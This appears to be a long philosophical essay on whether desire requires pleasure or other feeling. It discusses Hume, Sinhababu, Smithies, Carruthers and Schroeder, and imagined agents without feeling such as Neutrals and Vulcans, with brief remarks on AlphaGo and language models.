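Hume had already distinguished violent passions, which produce a noticeable emotion, from strong ones, which have a large effect on conduct. He thought custom could make a passion both strong and calm. A calm passion for some good can also become violent as the good gets nearer, because we imagine near things more vividly.

Hume illustrated this with a story from ancient Athens. Themistocles had a plan to make the city supreme at sea by burning the other Greek states' ships in a nearby port. The plan depended on secrecy, so the Athenians had him explain it only to Aristides, whose judgement they trusted. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected the plan. One historian took the vote as proof of their passion for justice. Hume was less impressed, because the Athenians had heard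 only that the plan was advantageous, an idea too general to picture. If they had been able to imagine ruling the sea, he thought, they might have voted the other way.

The Hedonic Aspect can explain why a strong desire might be calm. How much feeling a desire produces depends on its strength multiplied by how vividly the person imagines its object. A desire of strength 10 whose object is imagined with vividness 0.1 scores 1, while one of strength 4 with vividness 0.9 scores 3.6, so the person notices the weaker desire. In Sinhababu's reading of Hume, vivid images also increase a desire's power to motivate, but they increase its effects on feeling more sharply.

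A woman who pays into a pension every month may think that reason motivates her. If Hume is right that people mistake calm passions for reason, she is motivated by a calm desire for security in old age. Sinhababu observes that this explanation needs only one kind of motivating state, while the rationalist's needs two.

However, a Humean who calls every unfelt motive a calm passion faces the triviality objection again. The affective conception provides a test for whether such a motive is a desire. Suppose the woman learns that her pension fund has collapsed. If she is dismayed, she had the desire all along, but her circumstances had given her no occasion to feel it. If neither bad news nor the most vivid picture of a cold and hungry old age would trouble her, she has no such desire in the affective sense, unless something is interfering with her capacity to feel.

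### Pleasure in what one imagines

Smithies replaces belief with imagination because some desires may disappear once a person believes that they will or won't be satisfied. In his example, Charlotte wants to watch bossaball, a sport she once saw on television, and part of its appeal is that she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. She would lose interest if she came to believe that she would see it again, or that she never would. She has a desire, but no stable disposition to be pleased on learning that she will get what she wants or displeased on learning that she won't. A defender of Strawson could say that she has a disposition that disappears whenever its trigger occurs. Smithies allows that this is coherent but thinks we don't need it, because Charlotte, while still uncertain, already enjoys the thought of watching bossaball.

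He therefore ties desire to imagination. On his account, someone desires that p if she takes, or is disposed to take, pleasure in the prospect of p when she imagines it, or displeasure in the prospect of not-p. The strength of the desire corresponds to the degree of pleasure. Unlike Sinhababu's analysis, his has no condition about action. If someone delights in imagining a holiday but does nothing to arrange it, Smithies must count her desire as strong, while a Humean who measures strength by motivation will count it as weak.

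The account depends on a distinction between enjoying the act of imagining and enjoying what one imagines. If a quirk of the nervous system gave a man pleasant sensations in his toes whenever he imagined rain, that alone wouldn't make him want rain. People who enjoy imagining the murders in a horror film take pleasure in being mildly frightened, but Smithies says they take none in the murders. By contrast, Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* takes pleasure in the love she imagines from Demetrius, although it pains her that he does not love her.

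Daydreams are a harder case. A man with a family and a job may enjoy imagining a life alone in the woods, and may deny that he has any desire to live that way. Smithies replies that the man does have this desire, but that it would be misleading for him to mention it because his desire to stay with his family is much stronger. This is plausible if he sometimes checks the price of cabins, but less so if he would refuse to go even when offered a cabin, a free year and his family's blessing. The man might reply, as the horror fan could, that he enjoys the daydream and not the life it depicts. But if we can tell these pleasures apart only by asking what he would choose, the account still relies on motivation as evidence of what he wants, even if it doesn't define desire in terms of motivation.

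### Masked feeling and missing feeling

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but the foam stops it from breaking when someone drops it. Philosophers say that the foam *masks* the glass's disposition to break. A toughened glass survives the same fall because it lacks that disposition.

Smithies applies this distinction to Barbara, who is watching bossaball in a bar. She is depressed without knowing it and feels completely numb. She wants to keep watching because she hopes to start enjoying the game, so when the bartender offers to change the channel, she asks him not to. Normally she would be mildly pleased if he did as she asked and displeased if he ignored her. On Smithies's view, she still has the disposition to feel these things, but her depression masks it.

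Barbara's case also bears on whether desire explains pleasure or pleasure explains desire. Chris Heathwood analyses pleasure as a combination of desire and belief, so that being pleased that it is sunny is just wanting it to be sunny and believing that it is. If he is right, explaining desire as a disposition to feel pleasure is circular. But Barbara wants to be watching the game and believes that she is, yet she isn't pleased. Heathwood distinguishes merely *behavioural* desires from *affective* ones, and has suggested that happiness depends on satisfying affective desires. Smithies replies that Barbara's desire is affective, since it disposes her to feel pleasure. Heathwood could require an affective desire to actually please its owner whenever she believes it is satisfied, but this would make his account trivial.

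Barbara's depression may have removed her disposition rather than masked it, since people can lose their interests altogether. Smithies acknowledges, citing Timothy Schroeder, that the difference is hard to explain in more basic terms, but he points out that everyone who believes in dispositions has this problem. Smith could settle the question by citing Barbara's request to the bartender as evidence of a goal, but Smithies can't, because he denies that motivation is enough for desire.

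It is reasonable to think that Barbara had the disposition throughout her depression if she enjoyed bossaball before she became ill, if her numbness extends to music and food, and if her pleasure in the game returns as soon as the depression lifts. If she has to learn to like bossaball again, she probably lost the disposition. Sinhababu once suggested that depression stops desires from becoming active, so that they cause neither pleasure nor motivation, although the person may still know that she has them. This may describe someone who stays in bed all day, but it doesn't describe Barbara, who is still trying to keep the game on.

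An affective Humean can appeal to masking to say that some people who act without feeling anything are still acting on desires. This does not help with Mogensen's Artemis, who has never had the capacity for affect. She has no disposition to feel that could be masked, just as toughened glass has no fragility for packing foam to mask.

### Wanting the means

People do many things that give them no pleasure in themselves. Fred Feldman describes Bob, who has run out of beer and whose car has broken down. Bob walks a long way to the shop in the hot sun, and he doesn't enjoy the walk or carrying a heavy case home. Feldman concludes that Bob wants to take the walk but finds nothing pleasant in the idea of it.

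Smithies has two replies. Bob may take pleasure in the walk as a means, just as people enjoy making progress towards something they want. He may be annoyed if a parade blocks his route and pleased if he finds a way round it. Alternatively, if Bob has no such feelings about the walk, Smithies is willing to say that he doesn't want to take it. Bob's desire for beer and his belief that he must walk to get it are enough to explain what he does.

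Both replies are compatible with the claim that action requires desire, since Bob's desire for beer motivates the walk either way. Sinhababu would say that Bob reasons from this desire, and his belief about the shop, to a desire to walk there. Sinhababu would then need to apply the Hedonic Aspect carefully. When Bob finds the way round the parade, his chances of completing the walk and of getting beer both rise, and it would be odd to expect twice the pleasure because we have counted two desires.

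### Does feeling explain how people know what they want?

A host has to ask a guest or watch what he does to find out whether he wants another glass of wine, but the guest can usually tell without watching himself. Smithies thinks his account explains why. On that account, when the guest imagines another glass and feels pleasure at the thought, the pleasure is an occurrence of the desire, so he knows what he wants by knowing how he feels. If the desire were a disposition to act, Smithies argues, the guest would have to infer it from his feelings, as Krista Lawlor describes, or rely on some inner monitoring mechanism. Smithies objects that we often know what we want without inferring it. A monitoring mechanism might be reliable, but he doesn't think reliability alone could justify the beliefs it produced.

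This is a good explanation of how people know some of their desires, but it covers fewer cases than the argument requires. Barbara knows she wants the game left on. She can't know this from her pleasure in imagining the game, because she is numb. If she knows it some other way, other people may sometimes know their desires that way too.

Intentions raise the same doubt. A woman who has decided to leave at six knows that she intends to, without having to observe herself or notice a pleasant feeling. Whatever explains this knowledge might also explain how people know about desires that consist in dispositions to act. Smithies could reply that the woman is in a special position because she made a decision, whereas nobody decides to be thirsty. This seems right about thirst, but it is less clear for a considered desire to change jobs.

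The argument also counts against Sinhababu's mixed account, though less strongly. If a desire must motivate as well as please, someone who enjoys the thought of wine still needs to know he has a tendency to pursue it. But he could take his pleasure as good evidence that he does, since most people have a lifetime's experience of the two going together.

### Does feeling explain why desires give reasons?

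Smithies's other main argument starts from the claim that every intrinsic desire gives its owner some justifying reason to pursue its object. Someone who would rather have gin than vodka, for example, has some reason to order gin, though not a sufficient one if she has evidence that the bottle contains petrol. Warren Quinn's example of a man who switches on radios suggests that a bare disposition to act provides no such reason. So an intrinsic desire must involve something more, and Smithies argues that this is pleasure. Someone who feels pleasure in imagining the taste of gin is evaluating it positively, even if she has no beliefs about what is valuable. Small children and animals can therefore have reasons without having theories about value.

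*Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, by Smithies and Weiss, contains an earlier version of the argument. It relies on the principle that someone has a reason to do something only if it is rational for her to believe, on reflection alone, that she has one. A person can discover by reflection that she is attracted to gin. But she would have to discover a bare disposition to order gin by watching herself at bars, and the discovery would not make ordering it seem any more sensible. At that time Smithies described the relevant feelings as attraction and aversion, and denied that feelings of desire were pleasures. He now thinks that he and Weiss overlooked the pleasure people take in what they imagine.

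Shaw (2020), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the feel of these experiences explains why it is rational to act on them. Shaw first distinguishes several senses of "providing a reason". If a woman believes that the room is on fire, her belief makes it rational for her to run, but the fire is what counts in favour of running. An attraction could similarly make a choice rational without counting in its favour.

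Shaw then examines an argument by Ruth Chang, who imagines a donkey between two identical bales of hay. The donkey feels like having the one on the left. Chang thinks it would be puzzling if he went right, and infers that his attraction gave him a reason to go left. Shaw agrees that it would be puzzling but compares it with a failure of inference. If someone believes that P, and that P implies Q, but doesn't conclude that Q, we suspect that she is tired or distracted. We needn't suppose that having those beliefs was itself a reason to believe Q. Similarly, an animal that ignores its attractions may not be functioning normally. Shaw suggests that attractions have their role in rational choice because of their function, not because of what they feel like.

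Even if feeling explains why some desires give reasons, the conclusion about the nature of desire depends on the premise that all intrinsic desires do. As Smithies notes, T. M. Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit reject that premise. Smith's argument about goals doesn't depend on it, since it concerns motivating reasons, and a state can explain what someone does without making the action sensible. A defender of the motivational conception can say that the man with the radios does have a desire, though a pointless one.

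### Pleasure as information about value

Peter Carruthers gives feeling an even larger role in desire, but he understands pleasure in an unusual way. In *Explaining our Actions* (2025), which he summarises in *Pleasure and Desire*, he argues that pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue. He takes a desire to be a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When someone considers going for a swim, her brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined swim with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. This becomes part of how she represents the swim, as something pleasant or unpleasant.

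On this view, desires can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. Someone who finds the thought of a poisonous berry delightful misrepresents the berry's value. Carruthers infers that philosophers are wrong to say that the world should fit our desires. He thinks it should instead fit the intentions that result from weighing up our desires, and the automatic urges to act that accompany desires. If he is right, Smith's argument from goals shows that agents have intentions or urges, but not that they have the states Carruthers calls desires.

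The inference seems too quick, because one state might both represent a swim as valuable and set a goal that persists until the swimmer reaches the water. Holton made a similar point about besires. But Carruthers can answer that in humans separate components do these two things, and that we need science to find this out.

Carruthers's account also doesn't fit neatly among the affective ones, because he holds that pleasure can be unconscious. His example is signals from the gut that register sugar and fat. A creature whose pleasures were all unconscious could apparently have desires in his sense without ever feeling anything good or bad. Strawson and Smithies explain desire by conscious feeling, so they would deny that this creature had desires.

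### Feeling as an effect of reward

Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) offers an alternative to both traditions. The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder argues that only reward is essential. By "reward" he means a signal that drives a particular kind of learning, not a treat or an enjoyable feeling. In human beings, he identifies this signal with the release of dopamine. On his theory, to desire that p is to have a capacity to represent that p which contributes to this signal. When Nora finds tea at the back of the shelf, seeing it helps to produce the signal, which strengthens her tendency to look there next time.

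The reward system also affects the parts of the brain that start movements and those that produce pleasure. This is why people usually pursue what they want and enjoy getting it. Schroeder considers these normal effects of a desire, but thinks a desire could exist without either. Barbara would therefore pose no special problem for him. He could say that seeing the game still contributes to her reward signal, and that her depression has interrupted one of the signal's usual effects.

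Sinhababu uses Schroeder's account of the neurology to support the claim that the same states cause both motivation and pleasure. But in 2005 Sinhababu denied that desire is necessarily a capacity that contributes to a reward or punishment signal. Suppose a brain injury stops a woman from learning from such signals, but she still longs for tea, makes it and enjoys it. Most people would say that she wants tea. Schroeder can reply that desire is like water. We first identify water by its look and taste, but it turns out to be H2O, so something with the same look and taste might not be water. This reply works only if "desire" refers to whatever underlies its familiar effects in humans, and not to the effects themselves. Sinhababu assumes that it refers to the effects when he tests his analysis on imagined creatures.

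### Does action still require desire?

The accounts have different consequences for the first Humean thesis, the claim that nobody acts without a desire.

| Account | What a desire requires | What follows for action without desire |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | Being disposed to be pleased or displeased, with no need for a present disposition to act | An agent incapable of feeling would seem to act without desire |
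| Sinhababu | Dispositions both to feel and to be motivated | Creatures without feeling could act without desire, but human beings never do |
| Heathwood | A disposition to act for behavioural desires, and a disposition to feel for affective ones | Action may always involve a behavioural desire, but it doesn't follow that it involves an affective one |
| Smithies | A disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure in what one imagines | People can act from belief alone |
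| Carruthers | A representation with pleasure or displeasure built in | Agents could act without desire if they formed intentions without pleasure or displeasure |
| Schroeder | A capacity to represent something that contributes to a reward signal | An agent with no reward system would act without desire, whatever it could feel |

Strawson's position is less definite than his entry suggests. Sinhababu reads him as inclined to count the motives of creatures without affect as desires. But Strawson also wrote that a creature incapable of any affective state could not have genuine conscious desires, and that a creature must be capable of conscious desire to desire anything at all.

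Smithies is the only one of these philosophers who uses his account of desire to reject the Humean theory outright. He thinks someone might do his duty because he believes it is right, without feeling pleasure at the thought of doing it or displeasure at the thought of failing. On Smithies's account, this person acts without a desire because he lacks the feelings that a desire requires. But this definition determines only what to call the person's state. To refute the theory, Smithies's argument also requires that someone could act this way, and to refute Sinhababu's version, it requires that a human being could.

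Smithies and Weiss offer a more general reason to think that action doesn't require feeling. They argue that a creature with no affective experience, which they call an affective zombie, could have states with exactly the same role in producing action as our feelings of attraction and aversion. If they are right, an affective Humean can't show from the nature of action alone that it requires feeling. Carruthers describes the role of pleasure and displeasure in decision-making as "near-ubiquitous", and he also stops short of saying that feeling is indispensable to action. An affective version of the first thesis allows no exceptions, so even if he is right, a Humean who accepts that thesis must still explain any decisions in which pleasure and displeasure play no role.

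## Agents without feeling, imagined and actual

Philosophers have described many agents like Artemis, who acts on reflection and never feels anything good or bad. The most humanlike are the Neutrals, whom Sinhababu invented to test his account of desire.

### The Neutrals

Neutrals live on another planet. An observer couldn't tell them from us, but they are psychologically incapable of pleasure or displeasure. When a Neutral sees his baby about to crawl into a busy street, he moves quickly towards her. He attends to nothing else, and he sees and hears what a human father would. But he feels no fear as he starts to move, and no horror later when he imagines arriving too late. Neutrals laugh and cry at the things that make us laugh and cry, but they feel no pleasure or sadness when they do.

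Sinhababu thinks that some of the Neutrals' movements are actions, but that none of their mental states are desires. Something in the father drives him towards his baby, but Sinhababu won't call it a desire, because he thinks a desire has to involve feelings of pleasure and displeasure. If he is right on both counts, the claim that action requires desire is false of the Neutrals.

The reader who had said he would not murder Sinhababu for his money disagreed. He was willing to say that Neutrals have desires, but he admitted that this was an intuition and asked whether there was an argument for the other view. Sinhababu replied that many philosophers, including Kant, have believed in two kinds of motivation. One is passion or inclination, which they associated with pleasure, and the other comes from reason. Neutrals are supposed to have only the second kind. He added that it is no accident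 that we describe people who seem to lack emotion as acting "dispassionately".

This reply shows that there is a concept of desire narrower than the concept of whatever moves people, but not that the word "desire" always expresses the narrower concept. Nobody is puzzled by the idea that a judge who weighs the evidence dispassionately may still want to reach the right verdict.

Suppose neither man could use the words "desire" and "want". They would still agree that the father has a goal, that he believes he can reach it by running, that he acts, and that he feels nothing. It is hard to find any further fact about him on which they would disagree. Their disagreement affects the Humean theory only because the theory contains the word "desire". But if the father acts, then action does not require feeling, whatever we mean by "desire".

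It also matters why a creature feels nothing. Galen Strawson had earlier described the Aldebaranians, who have beliefs and sensations and move about in apparently purposeful ways, but have no affect. Sinhababu points out that they might lack feelings only because they can't imagine anything and always know exactly what will happen, so they have no daydreams, shocks or nice surprises. He thinks they already have desires if they would feel delight and disappointment once they acquired an imagination or became uncertain about the future, but not if they would still feel nothing. The Neutral father is like the Aldebaranians in the second case, since he imagines the accident and feels nothing.

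Sinhababu's dissertation describes the Neutrals slightly differently, which makes the case more awkward for an affective Humean. There the Neutrals differ from us in that their *motivational* states have no connection with pleasure or displeasure. Read literally, this lets a Neutral enjoy a warm bath, as long as his enjoyment has nothing to do with what he pursues. He would then have affect but no affective desires. So even if a Humean is right that only beings with some capacity for feeling can have goals, she has not yet shown that each of their goals depends on that capacity.

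### What people say about wanting without feeling

Sinhababu told many philosophers and non-philosophers about the Neutrals. All of them said that Neutrals act, but they were divided about whether Neutrals have desires, and many felt torn. He argues that if being able to cause action were enough to make a state a desire, people who judge that Neutrals act should also judge that they have desires. Since not everyone did, he concludes that the concept of desire involves more than the ability to cause action.

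He gives no figures for this informal poll, and he was asking about his own example. The inference is also weaker than it looks, because people can be surer of a premise than of something that follows from it. Children may be certain that a figure is a square but divided about whether it is a rectangle, although every square is a rectangle. We would also expect this split if "desire" has two senses and the question doesn't indicate which one is meant.

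In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz had people rate how natural various sentences about a corporation sounded. They found it natural to say that the corporation wants, intends or believes something, and much less natural to say that it feels pain or experiences joy. This suggests that the ordinary word "want" doesn't imply feeling. But someone who says that a company wants to change its image may be talking loosely about its directors, who do have feelings.

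An earlier survey points the other way. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. The capacities formed two clusters, which the researchers called experience and agency. Desire fell under experience, with hunger, pain and pleasure, while planning and self-control fell under agency. However, the survey explained desire as longing or hoping for things, and "longing" already suggests feeling.

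Both results make sense if people sometimes use words like "want" for a goal and sometimes for a felt attraction. Neither study presented people with an individual who pursues goals and is known to feel nothing. Even a study that did would only show how people use the words, not whether the father's goal lacks something important that ours have.

### Vulcans and the man with the radios

Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, thinks that desire without feeling lacks something important, the power to give an agent reasons. He develops the idea in reply to David Chalmers, who describes beings called Vulcans in *Reality+* (2022). Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious but have no positive or negative feelings, such as happiness, suffering, pleasure or pain, unlike Spock in *Star Trek*, who has at least a few emotions. Chalmers supposes that a Vulcan might want to advance science,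 help other people, start a family or make money. She values and pursues these goals but takes no pleasure in achieving them.

Smithies warns that when we imagine a Vulcan, we can easily leave in too much feeling. He borrows a case from Fred Feldman in which an injured motorcyclist has been given an anaesthetic so strong that he has no sensations, yet he feels pleased to be alive. So a Vulcan must lack more than bodily pleasures and pains. She can't feel pleased that her experiment worked, disappointed that it failed, or drawn to the problem in the first place. She also differs from a depressed person, whose capacity for feeling is usually reduced but not gone. Without any feelings, it is less obvious what it means to say that she values science.

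To show that pursuing a goal isn't enough for desire, Smithies returns to Quinn's man who switches on radios. The man doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies adds that he acts intentionally, not by reflex. For example, he won't press a button he believes is wired to explosives. But he doesn't enjoy turning radios on, isn't bothered when he sees one off, and never feels an urge to turn it on.

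Smith's account of desire implies that this man desires that radios be on. Smithies denies this because he holds that every intrinsic desire gives its owner some reason to act. The man's desire would be intrinsic, since he doesn't turn on radios for the sake of anything else, but he has no reason to turn them on, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. Smithies concludes that the Vulcans' goals aren't desires either, because the Vulcans also lack the feelings that would give them reasons.

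The man's behaviour is pointless, but he lacks more than feeling. His motive is unconnected with anything else he cares about, and he can't say what is good about a radio's being on. If he felt a glow of pleasure whenever he thought about a humming radio, his habit would make a little more sense, in the way that popping bubble wrap does. A Vulcan doctor who feels nothing might still treat malaria because she believes that her patients' suffering is bad for them. She might give up a better salary, change her methods when they fail, and be able to explain why the work matters. What she does would make much more sense than turning on radios for pleasure.

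Smithies would answer that the doctor's belief about suffering can't be the source of her reason. A belief about value is justified or unjustified, and if it is justified, it only passes on whatever reasons support it. But the source may be the patients' suffering itself, since Smithies allows that morality might give people reasons whether or not they have matching desires. The doctor could then have a good reason to treat her patients and act on it. In Smithies's terms, she would be acting without a desire but not pointlessly, and she would resemble the man with the radios only superficially.

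Quinn's man also differs from the Neutrals and Vulcans in that he doesn't want to cause an explosion and, apart from his odd habit, may have an ordinary emotional life. He is therefore an agent with one motive that involves no feeling, not an agent without feeling. If a human being could be in that state, he would be a counterexample even to an affective Humean theory restricted to human beings. Quinn describes the state but gives no evidence that anyone could be in it. People with real compulsions typically feel tension when they resist, which is the kind of displeasure that Quinn's description excludes.

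### The moral status of Vulcans

Chalmers introduced Vulcans to find out what gives a being moral status, by which he means that we have to consider its welfare when we decide what to do. He begins with a runaway trolley that will kill a conscious human being unless the driver diverts it towards five zombies, who function as we do but experience nothing. Chalmers thinks the driver should kill the zombies. But he thinks it would be wrong to kill a planet of Vulcans to save one ordinary human being, and "monstrous" to kill a single Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. He concludes that a being must be conscious to have moral status, but needn't be able to feel good or bad.

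Smithies agrees that killing the Vulcan would be monstrous. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to save an hour, though neither has welfare. He suggests that Vulcans may matter in a similar way, because beings with welfare value them.

This explanation works best for a Vulcan with human friends. Suppose a Vulcan has lived alone for years on a remote moon, working on a proof, and nobody else knows she exists. If it would still be wrong to kill her for convenience, and wrong because of what it does to *her*, then the comparison with the rainforest fails. Smithies could reply that her mind has value whether or not anyone appreciates it, just as he thinks a beautiful world would have value even if nobody saw it. On this view, destroying her would be wrong but she herself would lose nothing, which many people will find hard to accept given that she hasn't finished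 her proof.

This is much easier to accept about the Blob, an alien that Smithies imagines drifting along the ocean floor. Blobs see and think, but they can't move themselves and don't care about anything, including whether they continue to exist. A Blob shown something red may think "that is red", but it doesn't care whether the red thing stays. Smithies finds it implausible that anything could be good or bad for such a creature. He explains this with what he calls the Resonance Constraint, the principle that something can be good for you only if it resonates with what you intrinsically desire. Blobs have no desires, so nothing can be good for them.

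Unlike the Vulcan, the Blob pursues no goals. To extend his verdict from the Blob to the Vulcan, Smithies needs his claim that goals without feeling aren't desires. He also argues that Chalmers can't safely reject this claim. If having goals were enough for desire, zombies would have desires too, since they pursue goals just as Vulcans do, and we would lose the explanation of why zombies have no welfare.

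Smithies compares his argument with that of Luke Roelofs, who defends an intermediate position called *motivational sentientism*. Roelofs holds that a being has welfare and moral status only if it has a kind of consciousness that can rationally motivate it, by giving it reasons to act. This excludes zombies, because they aren't conscious. It may include Vulcans, because Roelofs doesn't require the motivating experiences to be pleasant or unpleasant. If the Vulcan doctor's conscious recognition of her patients' suffering gives her a reason to help them, she might qualify. Smithies is stricter and holds that only affective consciousness gives reasons of the right sort. Delon, in *Agential value*, is more permissive than Roelofs. He argues that things can be positive or negative for beings that aren't sentient at all, and that such beings would therefore have moral status.

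Animals create a difficulty for the constraint. Smithies suggests that some simple animals may like or dislike what happens to them without being able to imagine that things might be different. On his hedonic theory of desire, to desire something is to take pleasure in imagining it, so these animals would have no desires. But he thinks that an animal in pain surely has a welfare, so he revises the constraint to include pleasure as well as desire. Vulcans still fail the revised test, but Smithies now concedes that a being can have a welfare without desires.

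None of this provides an independent way to decide whether Vulcans have desires. Smithies argues from his theory of desire to a conclusion about their welfare. Someone who is more confident that killing a Vulcan would wrong her than that this theory is true can argue in reverse and conclude that the theory is mistaken.

### Creatures that feel but don't act

If we gave a Blob strong feelings about its surroundings, it would resemble one of Strawson's Weather Watchers. Strawson thinks these creatures have desires about the weather, although they are incapable of any behaviour.

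Even if he is right, the Weather Watchers are not a counterexample to the claim that every action requires a desire, because they never act. That claim is compatible with desires that never lead to action, just as "every fire requires oxygen" is compatible with oxygen in which nothing burns. They are a problem only for someone who thinks that a desire is, at least in part, a disposition to act.

Sinhababu does think this, and he again distinguishes two versions of the story. In the first, a Weather Watcher would try to wave if she came to believe that waving would bring out the sun. Her desire then has its normal connection with action, but she has never had an opportunity to show it. In the second, she wouldn't try even if she had this belief, and Sinhababu denies that she has a desire. Smithies disagrees about the second version. If she would be pleased by sunshine and came to believe that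 prayer would produce it, he thinks she would have a reason to pray, whether or not that reason moved her, and he takes this to be enough for desire.

Strawson was reluctant to credit the Weather Watchers with dispositions to act, because almost anything has such a disposition if we allow enough changes. A table would go for a walk if someone rearranged its particles in the right way. Sinhababu answers that we can restrict what counts as a trigger for a disposition. Giving a creature a new belief is a reasonable trigger, but rebuilding it from its particles is not. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, uses a similar restriction to support Strawson. If anything that would enable people to get what they want counts as a trigger, then everyone with a desire will count as disposed to act on it, but only because we have set the conditions so generously.

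Smith (1998) replied to Strawson in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*. Smithies reads one of Smith's objections as saying that defining desire by pleasure leads to psychological hedonism, the view that people act only for the sake of pleasure. The objection fails against the theory that Smithies defends. Parents may enjoy looking after their children without doing it for the enjoyment. Similarly, a Weather Watcher who would be delighted by sunshine wants the sunshine rather than the delight.

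The same sceptical reader invented the Listful as a counterpart to the Neutrals. The Listful can move about, and they have states that feel just like our desires. Most Listful children, for example, have such a state about sweets and are happy when they get some, but they are no more likely to pursue sweets than anything else. Sinhababu thought it pretty clear that the Listful lack desires, and he accepted that the Neutrals, whose states motivate but never please, were the harder case. Although he treats feeling and motivation as equally necessary for desire, motivation therefore seems to matter more to his own concept of it.

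In David Lewis's example of mad pain, a man feels pain just as we do, but his pain has different causes and effects. In Smithies's version, the man holds his hand over a flame and hates what he feels, but the displeasure makes him keep his hand there. Smithies argues that he wants the pain to stop, although he has no motivation to stop it. Like the Weather Watchers, he is supposed to have a desire that doesn't motivate him.

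But the madman keeps his hand over the flame, and on Smithies's account he has no desire to do so. If this is an intentional action, the case contains action without desire after all. As with the radios, this is because Smithies requires every desire to involve pleasure in its object. The case doesn't contain action without feeling, because displeasure drives the man's behaviour throughout, though in the opposite direction from usual.

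### From imagining to possibility

Being able to imagine a Neutral is some evidence, but not proof, that one could exist, in the broadest sense of "could". An affective Humean might say that feeling is part of the nature of action, just as being H2O is part of the nature of water, and that the Neutrals only appear to act.

This would be plausible if we used "action" as we use "water", for whatever turns out to underlie the familiar examples. But we seem to use it for behaviour that an agent guides by her goals and her view of how to achieve them, and the Neutral father's behaviour fits that description. Nobody Sinhababu asked hesitated to say that Neutrals act, which is significant even though his poll was informal.

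A better objection concerns pleasure. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. If pleasure is just the state that makes people smile, seek more of the same and so on, then any creature with such a state has pleasure, and the story of the Neutrals is contradictory. But we can remove the laughter and tears from the story, along with many of pleasure's other effects, and be left with someone like Artemis, who merely pursues what she judges good. The functionalist could insist that she must have pleasures too, because pursuing something is enough for being pleased by the thought of it. This would save the claim that all agents have affect, but only by using "affect" as broadly as critics say Humeans use "desire".

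So there is a good case that agents without feeling are metaphysically possible. It is less clear that they are nomologically possible, because an imagined case usually includes no account of how the creature works. The Neutrals are poor candidates for real existence because they are so much like us. Chalmers has argued that under the actual laws of nature, a system organised exactly as we are would have experiences like ours. If he is right, a planet of perfect human mimics without feelings could exist only under different laws. Any real agent without affect would probably have to be organised differently from us, and it would have no reason to behave as if it had feelings.

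### Animals and machines

A bacterium can swim towards sugar, and few people think that it enjoys the taste. But it has no belief about how to get sugar, and it can't work out another route when something blocks its way. If this is action, it is not the kind that desires and means-end beliefs explain. A crow that uses a stick to reach food is a much better example of an agent, but it is harder to be confident that it feels nothing. The more an animal's behaviour resembles ours, the stronger the case for attributing both goals and feelings to it. Insects fall somewhere between bacteria and crows, and it is difficult to tell whether they have either.

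Some animals may pose a problem for particular affective accounts without being Neutrals. Smithies describes creatures that have likes and dislikes but no imagination. If one of them crawls away from something painful, and this counts as an action, it acts with feeling but without a desire in his sense. On Sinhababu's analysis it may well have a desire, since a creature can qualify if its pleasure rises as success becomes more likely, whether or not it can imagine success. An affective Humean who wants the theory to cover animals therefore has a reason to prefer Sinhababu's broader condition.

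Smithies also discusses the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's experiments on rats. When experimenters raised the rats' dopamine levels, the rats ran faster to sugary food but didn't lick their lips any more often when they ate it. Some even ate food that seemed to disgust them. Smithies compares them to the man with the radios, because they appear to have a motive without taking pleasure in its object. But lip-licking indicates how a rat reacts to food in its mouth, not how it feels about food it is running towards. The rats also plainly had feelings of some kind. The experiments may show that the strength of a motive can vary independently of enjoyment, but they don't show that an animal incapable of feeling could have motives.

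Machines avoid one of these difficulties, because a machine's complicated behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling when we know that its designers did not try to give it any. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses moves according to how likely they are to lead to a win. If that amounts to acting on a goal, and if AlphaGo feels nothing, then agents without affect already exist.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, gives a reason to deny that AlphaGo has a goal in the full sense. It holds that complex desires must be built out of simpler ones in a mind's parts, and that AlphaGo has no such parts. This builds on Daniel Dennett's 2017 suggestion, which drew on Terrence Deacon's work, that real minds consist of parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency themselves. Deacon traces such caring back to physical processes that keep one another going. The abstract extends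 the point more tentatively to large language models, and borrows Keith Frankish's description of them as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt".

The argument relies on a contrast between a stereotypical corporation and a volunteer club. The corporation still aims at profit when it replaces an employee, but the club's aims change when it loses a member, because they are a compromise among what its members want. The club is also harder to fool, because each member would have to be deceived about something different, whereas altering the numbers in a spreadsheet could make the corporation appear to reach its goal. AlphaGo resembles the corporation because its goal is no more complex than a thermostat's, even though its model of the game is intricate.

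This is a real difference between kinds of goal, but it doesn't follow that only the club has a goal. The corporation may pursue profit for decades, through changes of product, staff and country, and a simple aim that is easy to counterfeit can still explain what it does. The argument also gives little help to an affective Humean. On this view, AlphaGo lacks a certain kind of organisation, not a capacity for pleasure, and *Desire homuncularism* allows that a non-biological system could in principle have that organisation. Such a machine would really care about its goals in the sense the abstract describes, and we would still have to ask whether it felt anything.

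### Does flexible choice need feeling?

Another of Sinhababu's readers thought that the Neutrals couldn't behave as he described, because a mind without emotion wouldn't work. On this reader's view, disappointment is what we experience when our brains break the link between an action and a result that no longer follows from it. Suppose a monkey learns that pressing a button gives it access to food. If someone disconnects the button, the monkey's frustration loosens the link, and it starts to try other things. The reader said that a robot could laugh and cry according to a script, but that people would eventually find out it was doing so.

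The reader is probably right that a creature which never revised its habits would soon look nothing like a human being. But the example explains why an agent needs some process that weakens unsuccessful habits, not why that process must feel like anything. Simple learning programs become less likely to repeat a move when it stops working. If they do this without frustration, then revising a habit doesn't require it.

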